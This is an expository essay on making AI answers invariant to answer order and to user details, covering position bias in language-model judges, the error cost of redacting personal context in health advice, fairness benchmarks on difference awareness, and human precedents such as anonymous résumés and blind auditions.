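Developers often use a language model as a judge to decide which of two answers is better. The result shouldn't depend on which answer comes first. There are only two orders, so a system can query the judge with both and average the probabilities it gives each answer. As with the boiler service's four versions, this makes the result exactly invariant to order for any judge. If the judge only names a winner, ordinary code can accept an answer that wins in both orders and declare a tie otherwise. Both methods double the number of queries.

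Whether that is worth paying for depends on the judge and on how close the answers are. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) swapped the order of the answers in 439 pairs, each containing a preferred and a rejected answer. Five language models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, hardly changed their verdicts. Eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text, were all biased by position. But the 2026 language models cost about 37 times as much, so asking a decision model in both orders is still about 18 times cheaper than asking a language model once.

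Close comparisons are harder. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four judges compare summaries of the same news articles, written to nearly equal length. When the judges had to pick a winner, swapping the order of the summaries reversed the verdict on a share of pairs that ranged from 24% for GPT-OSS-120B to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. If both orders had to agree to produce a winner, more than half of DeepSeek-V3.1's comparisons would therefore end in a tie.

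The judges usually picked whichever summary was next to the article. DeepSeek-V3.1 mostly picked the first summary when the article came before the summaries, and the second when it came after them. A judge's measured bias may therefore differ between prompt layouts, but asking with the summaries in both orders works with either layout.

Zarei and colleagues also let the judges answer "Equal" and told them to assess each summary on several criteria before deciding. Together, these changes reduced disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65%, counting cases where a judge said "Equal" in only one order. Unlike averaging, however, they do not guarantee invariance.

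Other recent measurements also vary widely. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), swapping the order of long answers reversed 55.6% of GPT-5.2's verdicts on one dataset and 78.7% of GPT-4o mini's on another. *BayesJudge* (2026) found almost no preference for either position in DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts changed with the order on 908 pairs of summaries, and on 794 of those it chose whichever summary came second.

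*Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how far the first position's share of wins was from one half. The difference ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen3 8B. Because the measure averages over pairs, it can be near zero even when a model favors the first position in some pairs and the second in others.

Much of this variation probably depends on how close the answers are. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) had judges decide which of two texts is easier to read, and found that most reversals occurred when human ratings of the texts were close. How often a judge reversed itself only weakly predicted how well it ranked the texts overall. Zarei and colleagues found almost no link between reversals and the similarity of the two summaries, but nearly all of their pairs were very similar.

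Swapping the order of two answers removes only the effect of order, because their length and tone stay the same. Before Zarei and colleagues equalized the lengths, the longer summary won 74% of the comparisons that had a winner. Lukassen and colleagues found an even larger effect of tone. When they rewrote the better answer in an emotional tone, the accuracy of a typical typed decision model fell from 99% to 42%. If the boiler service compares the landlord's and the tenant's statements, a judge with this bias could rule against an angry tenant whichever statement came first.

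## What is lost when answers cannot respond to the user

Rewriting both statements in a neutral tone would protect the angry tenant from such a judge. But some details about a user change the right answer, and a system that hides them will give some users the wrong one, however good its base model is.

### The smallest possible error

Suppose a system gives the same answer to every message in a group C. Let p(x) be the probability of receiving message x, and f(x) its correct answer. If the system answers y, the total probability of an error in this group is the sum of p(x) over all messages whose correct answer is not y. This sum is smallest when y is the answer that is correct most often, so

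error on C ≥ P(x in C) − max over y of P(x in C and f(x) = y)

Adding this up over all groups gives the lowest error that any invariant system can reach. *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) proves this for images and other continuous inputs too. A system reaches this bound by always giving each group its most common correct answer. Picking answers at random can't do better, because the expected error is then an average of the possible answers' errors, and an average can't be lower than its smallest value.

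For example, a classifier that ignores half-turns must give a 6 and a 9 the same label, because each is the other upside down. If the two digits are equally common, it gets at least half of them wrong. Ignoring half-turns causes no errors on 0 and 8, because they look the same upside down.

For numerical answers, the smallest possible mean squared error is the variance of the right answers within the group, as *On Uncertainty Calibration for Equivariant Functions* (2025) also explains. If a form omits the kind of fault, and repairs cost £200 in half the cases and £400 in the other half, the best single estimate is £300, which is always £100 off.

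Merging inputs does no harm when the reduced input still contains everything the right answer depends on. *Robot World Models Are Not Invariant to How the Actions Are Written* (2026) writes this condition as H(Y | full input) = H(Y | reduced input), where Y is the right answer and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Removing a landlord's bare opinion about who must pay meets this condition.

*A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) measured how merging too much reduces accuracy. It averaged the outputs of digit recognizers over groups of digits meant to be interchangeable in the task. When a group wrongly included 0, accuracy on that digit fell from 99.7% to 37.3%. The mistake could not be detected from the recognizers' confidence scores, because averaging had lowered their confidence along with their accuracy, but it could be detected by measuring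 accuracy on labeled test examples.

### A medication question

Overall accuracy can stay high even when a small group of users gets wrong answers. Suppose a health service often receives the question "Can I take ibuprofen for back pain?" For simplicity, assume that the right answer is "no" for the 5% of askers who are pregnant and "yes" for everyone else, although real advice also depends on the stage of pregnancy and on other conditions. A redaction step removes all personal details before the base model answers.

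| What the service does | Wrong answers overall | Wrong for pregnant users | Wrong for other users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always answers "yes" | 5% | 100% | 0% |
| Always answers "no" | 95% | 0% | 100% |
| Answers "yes" at random 95% of the time | 9.5% | 95% | 5% |
| Asks about pregnancy, and everyone answers correctly | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Asks about pregnancy, but 10% of pregnant users say "no" | 0.5% | 10% | 0% |

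Always answering "yes" makes the fewest errors of any single answer, but it is wrong for every pregnant user and no one else. Answering randomly nearly doubles the total error and barely helps pregnant users.

The bound also counts all errors equally. If a wrong "yes" does more than 19 times as much harm as a wrong "no", the least harmful single answer is "no", since 0.05 × 19 = 0.95. The service would then answer "no" to the 95% of its users for whom the painkiller is suitable.

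Redaction causes only part of the 5% error rate, because some pregnant users would never have mentioned their pregnancy. If 60% mention it, a perfect base model that reads the full message is still wrong for the other 40%, or 2% of all askers. Redaction adds the remaining 3 percentage points.

A follow-up question splits the group in two, so the bound applies to each part separately. The service can still be invariant to everything else. But the 95% of users who didn't need the question have to answer it, and users who had already mentioned their pregnancy have to say so again.

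The service could instead tell everyone "Yes, unless you are pregnant". This answer is correct whether or not the user is pregnant, so strict invariance need not cause errors if answers can contain conditions. But ibuprofen has other exceptions, such as having stomach ulcers or kidney disease, or taking certain other medicines. Each exception makes the answer longer, and users have to notice which ones apply to them.

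### Too much invariance

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) studied answers that stay the same when they should change, the opposite of the error designers usually worry about. They altered images of handwritten digits until people saw a different digit, but kept the changes within the limits that robust classifiers are meant to tolerate.

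One digit classifier came with a proof that it would correctly label at least 87% of the test images even if every pixel's brightness changed by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. On 100 images that a program had altered within this limit, the classifier kept the original label 96% of the time but agreed with human labelers only 63% of the time. On 50 images that a researcher had altered by hand, it agreed with human labelers only 12% of the time. The proof was sound, but it covered images that no longer showed the original digit.

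Robust classifiers were worse than an ordinary one at detecting when a change to an image altered the correct answer. When people read a program-altered image as a different digit from the original, the ordinary classifier agreed with them 51% of the time, and five robust ones agreed between 8% and 27% of the time. Certificates for edited text carry the same risk, since they can guarantee that an answer stays the same even when an edit changes the correct one.

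Tramèr and colleagues prove that a perfect measure of similarity, which would solve the problem, is as hard to build as a perfect classifier. Suppose a distance measure always places messages with the same right answer closer together than messages with different right answers. An engineer could then take one message known to have the answer "the landlord" and one known to have the answer "the tenant", and answer every new message by checking which of the two is closer. Anyone who could define the equivalence classes perfectly would therefore no longer need the base model. In practice, a designer can merge only the messages that clearly belong together, so some inconsistency remains.

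### When group differences should change the answer

Tests of fairness in language models often swap one group for another and count any change in the answer as bias. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 such benchmarks and found that a model that ignored group differences could do well on 32 of them. The paper introduced eight new benchmarks with 2,000 questions each. The two groups call for different answers in half of the questions and the same answer in the rest.

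Some benchmark questions have a factual basis. For example, US law allows a synagogue to consider only Reform Jews when hiring an executive director. Other questions depend on values, such as whether to make more effort to recruit Black Americans into an occupation where they are underrepresented. People who reject the values behind the answer key will also reject the key, so Wang, Phan and colleagues advise against averaging scores across the benchmarks.

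They use two scores. Let A be the number of questions on which the model correctly picks out one group, N the number of questions that call for this, and W the number of questions on which it picks out a group although both deserve the same treatment:

difference awareness = A / N

contextual awareness = A / (A + W)

A model that always treats groups alike scores zero on difference awareness. Replacing the group names with "Group A" and "Group B" limits the score to about 50% if their order is random, because the model can at best tell that a difference matters and guess which group it concerns.

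Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o scored between 0.95 and 1 on two older fairness tests but rarely above 0.75 on the new tests. Among ten models, the more capable ones tended to have better contextual awareness but not better difference awareness. Instructions to avoid bias lowered difference awareness in nearly every case. Given these instructions, some models that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation said that neither sex was.

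The problem persists in newer models. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna on the four value-based benchmarks. On questions about cultural appropriation, it scored 39.8% for difference awareness. They then told it to make sure its answer was unbiased and did not rely on stereotypes, and asked again. Its score fell to 2.1%.

### Advice with and without personal context

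The right answer to a health or money question depends on the individual more than on any group. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to such questions, written without personal details. OpenAI's o3 then rated each answer's safety on a seven-point scale, once for a generic user and once for a specific person invented by a health or finance professional. For people with several serious problems, such as chronic illness, debt and isolation, the rating dropped from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). For people with few problems, the generic rating was about right or slightly too low.

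Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, repeated the comparison with real conversations, which ChatGPT users in four countries had donated. They compiled a profile of each user from earlier chats, and Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the same answers with and without it:

| Country | Conversations | High-risk, rated without the profile | High-risk, rated with the profile |
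| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| India | 1,834 | 29.3% | 44.4% |
| Brazil | 2,772 | 26.1% | 42.7% |
| Nigeria | 566 | 38.3% | 51.8% |
| Pakistan | 485 | 36.5% | 51.1% |

About one in four conversations that looked low-risk became high-risk once the rater saw the profile. Only 6% to 10% of those that had looked high-risk became low-risk. Fitness advice changed most, with the share rated high-risk rising from 28–38% to 55–68%, depending on the country. Fasting or heavy lifting is fine for most people but dangerous for someone with an ulcer or recent surgery.

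These figures probably overstate the problem for ordinary users, because the comparison covers only people who had revealed something relevant to their health. A rater that has read a list of someone's illnesses may also rate more strictly in general. Giving the rater another user's profile would help test this.

Both studies show that the right advice depends on the person, but neither directly measures how much worse a model's answers get when a system hides that person's details. Two benchmarks come closer to measuring this. In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2026), eight models that process images and text gave safer answers when they received the user's background. Without it, they scored about 1 to 1.5, close to the minimum, on two of five measures. One of those measures rates how personal the answer is, so a generic answer would score badly. *CASTLE* (2026) found that student profiles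 raised the average safety of answers for every model in its comparison.

A model that has information about the user may still not use it well. In *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025), models received the user's profile in the system prompt, yet the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored only 32.2 for safety toward that user. GPT-4o scored 20.5. In the high-risk cases that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella examined, the user had usually already disclosed the relevant fact. ChatGPT adapted its tone and content to the user but did not add the warning or referral that the fact warranted. Those users would have lost little from redaction, since ChatGPT was already failing to act on the fact.

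### What neutral rewriting can remove

Redaction and canonicalization can also remove parts of a message that aren't about the user at all:

| Part of the message | Original | Neutral version | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact wording | "Make this friendlier: 'You broke it, you pay.'" | "Rewrite a request for payment." | The sentence to edit |
| Format | "Who pays? One line, in Polish." | "Who must pay?" | Length and language |
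| Tone | "I'm at my wits' end with this boiler." | "The boiler is broken." | The need for a kind reply |
| Urgency | "The boiler's out and I can smell gas!" | "The boiler is not working." | An emergency |
| Evidence in an opinion | "The tenant must pay, since the engineer found the valve forced open." | "Who must pay for a broken valve?" | The engineer's finding |

Researchers have measured some of these losses. In Ji and colleagues' jailbreak experiments, a single paraphrase lowered Vicuna's instruction-following rate by more than a third, probably in part because it dropped formatting requests. Weston and Sukhbaatar's extraction step removed the benefit of correct suggestions along with the harm of wrong ones.

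Evidence is hardest to handle when it appears inside an opinion. A careful redactor would reduce the last example to "An engineer found the valve forced open. Who must pay?" This keeps the evidence, but the model could still guess from it who sent the message, as it could from the boiler inspection and the reported leak.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *CauSM*, argue that users often express preferences only implicitly, so strict filtering could interfere with legitimate requests. They don't measure how often this would happen, and their own method adjusts the model's internals instead of filtering.

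### Anonymous résumés and blind auditions

Employers have tried hiding applicants' identities from human decision-makers. *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, 2015) evaluated an experiment by the French public employment service. A lottery determined whether firms that had agreed to take part received ordinary résumés or ones without names, addresses and other personal details.

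Anonymizing résumés hurt the people it was meant to help. Applicants from immigrant families or poor neighborhoods had about a 1 in 10 chance of an interview with ordinary résumés and a 1 in 22 chance with anonymous ones. For other applicants, the chance rose from about 1 in 8 to 1 in 6.

The researchers offer two explanations. The firms that volunteered may have been unusually open to minority applicants, so hiding identities removed an advantage those applicants had. Recruiters may also have been more forgiving of an employment gap when they knew the applicant had faced obstacles. Without the name and address, they held the gap against everyone equally. Firms that discriminate are less likely to volunteer, so the trial doesn't show what would happen if anonymous résumés were compulsory.

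Blind orchestra auditions have a better reputation. *Orchestrating Impartiality* (Goldin and Rouse, 2000) used records from major US orchestras, many of which had begun to hide candidates behind a screen. It compared the same musicians' results with and without a screen and found that the screen raised a woman's chance of advancing from certain preliminary rounds by 50%.

This evidence is weaker than its fame suggests. Goldin and Rouse reported large margins of error and, in semifinals, an effect in the opposite direction. In 2019, critics including the statistician Andrew Gelman argued that the data were too noisy to support the strong claims others had based on them. In a simple comparison that ignores who auditioned, women did relatively worse in blind rounds. Goldin and Rouse suggested that screens had encouraged more women to audition, including less experienced ones, so they relied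 on comparing the same musicians with and without screens.

The two cases differ in how much the decision-makers could still observe. A jury behind a screen hears nearly everything it is supposed to judge, but a recruiter with an anonymous résumé sees an employment gap and not what might explain it. Similarly, hiding the landlord's role from a language model leaves the question of liability intact, while hiding a pregnancy removes a fact the answer depends on.

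As with French firms, blinding a model can also remove a preference for a disadvantaged group. Both models in Christian and Mazor's study favored Black people without any instruction, so redaction would on average make their decisions less favorable to Black applicants. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the preference was justified.

The sizes of these effects don't carry over to models. Firms that volunteer aren't representative, and musicians can decide whether to audition. An operator can avoid both problems by running the same model on the same messages with and without redaction, then comparing the results for each group. Recruiters can't be tested this way because they would remember a résumé they had already assessed.

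Leakage is probably a bigger problem for models than for human juries. Some orchestras laid carpet so that the audition jury would not hear a woman's shoes, but a similar fix for text would have to hide every clue a language model can pick up.

### A blind verdict with a personal reply

If the user's details matter only for how to deliver the answer, the two-run arrangement suggested for the boiler service is enough. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) tested something similar on Reddit posts in which people ask whether they were in the wrong. They wanted models to be more receptive, which means showing that they understand the user's view even when they disagree with it.

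They compared each model's verdict on a first-person post with its verdict on a neutral, third-person version. The score is the share of posts on which the neutral version draws more blame, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 means that telling the story in the first person gives no advantage on average:

| Method | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No change | 0.47 | 0.49 |
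| Instruction to be more receptive | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Answer first, then rewrite that answer to be more receptive | 0.48 | 0.50 |

Claude's score of 0.56 means that the share of cases where the neutral version drew more blame was 12 percentage points higher than the share where it drew less. Separating the verdict from the delivery avoided this shift, and the replies still became much more receptive. The score is an average, though, so individual verdicts may still have changed.

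In an experiment with 200 people, warmer, more receptive versions of Reddit users' comments scored 1.5 points higher than the originals on a seven-point quality scale, even though they still told the post's author that they were in the wrong. Replies by models, which were already more receptive, gained only 0.13 points.

The first step in this study was not blind, because the model read the original post before reaching its verdict. The boiler service could improve on this by redacting the message first. It would also have to check that the final reply keeps the blind verdict. When Isley and colleagues had a model rewrite comments by Reddit users, 97.9% of the comments kept their original verdict. Printing the blind verdict above the reply would let users see any contradiction.

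This design can't fix the medication answer, because pregnancy changes the correct answer, not just how to deliver it. The blind copy would answer "yes", and the other copy would have to either pass on that bad advice or overrule it, which would make the answer depend on the user again.

### A short list of permitted facts

The medication service could instead pass on a few facts from a fixed list, such as whether the user is pregnant, has a stomach ulcer or takes blood thinners. The error bound then applies separately to each combination of facts. Suppose that, besides the 5% of people asking who are pregnant, another 3% take blood thinners and also need the answer "no". The smallest possible error is 3% if the list includes only pregnancy, and zero if it includes both facts.

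Five yes/no facts have only 32 combinations, so a pharmacist could check every answer in advance, as a lawyer could for the boiler form. If users tick the boxes themselves, the system remains invariant to everything not on the list.

Giving the model a few facts about the user recovers part of the lost safety. Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five such facts to each question. For the most vulnerable users, five facts raised the safety rating from 3 to almost 4, about halfway to the generic rating of 5. Ranking facts by their importance to professionals gave about the same results as ranking them by how likely users were to mention them, because the two top-five lists shared an average of 4.5 facts for health and 3.75 for finance. The remaining gap may reflect facts that were left out, or facts that the models had but did not use.

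Any permitted fact can also reintroduce bias. If the service passes on a user's age because it affects the dose, the base model may also explain things more condescendingly to older users. Collecting the facts also reduces users' privacy. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella suggest profiles that stay on the user's device, expire or remain under the user's control. Asking for the facts with each question avoids storing them but takes more of the user's time.

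### Redaction for some questions only

A system could also decide for each question whether to redact. It would hide the user's role in a question about who must pay, but keep the mention of a pregnancy in a question about a medicine. This works only if the system sorts the questions correctly.

Zhang and colleagues tested such a step without any redaction. They asked a model to decide whether group membership mattered in a question, then to answer it. These are the results for GPT-5.6 Luna on 2,000 questions about whether to support one group's entry into an occupation. The middle column follows from the other two:

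| Method | Correct when the group matters | Correct when it doesn't | Correct overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct answer | 76.8% | 44.0% | 60.4% |
| Second answer, after an instruction to be unbiased | 4.8% | 100% | 52.4% |
| Model first decides whether the group matters | 89.7% | 14.0% | 51.9% |
| Researchers supply the correct decision | 91.6% | 80.2% | 85.9% |

When the model was given the correct decision about whether the group mattered, it did far better than when it answered directly. When it had to decide, it said the group mattered in 96.7% of the questions, although the true share was half, and its overall accuracy fell. On questions about cultural appropriation it made the opposite mistake, saying the group mattered in only 10.6%. A redaction system that relied on these decisions would have hidden almost nothing in the first case and almost everything in the second.

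Even correct sorting does not always help. Supplying the correct decision raised overall accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.0% on questions about which of two phrases is more harmful.

The user's framing can also affect a sorting step that reads the full message. If a landlord writes "As the owner, I have special rights here", the step might classify the role as relevant and skip the redaction. The service could avoid this by letting users choose a topic from a menu, with a fixed table of the facts permitted for each topic. For "Who pays for repairs?", the table would permit the fault and its cause, and for "Can I take this medicine?", it would permit pregnancy, illnesses and other medicines. But some users would choose the wrong topic, and a question that belongs to two topics would need the facts for both.
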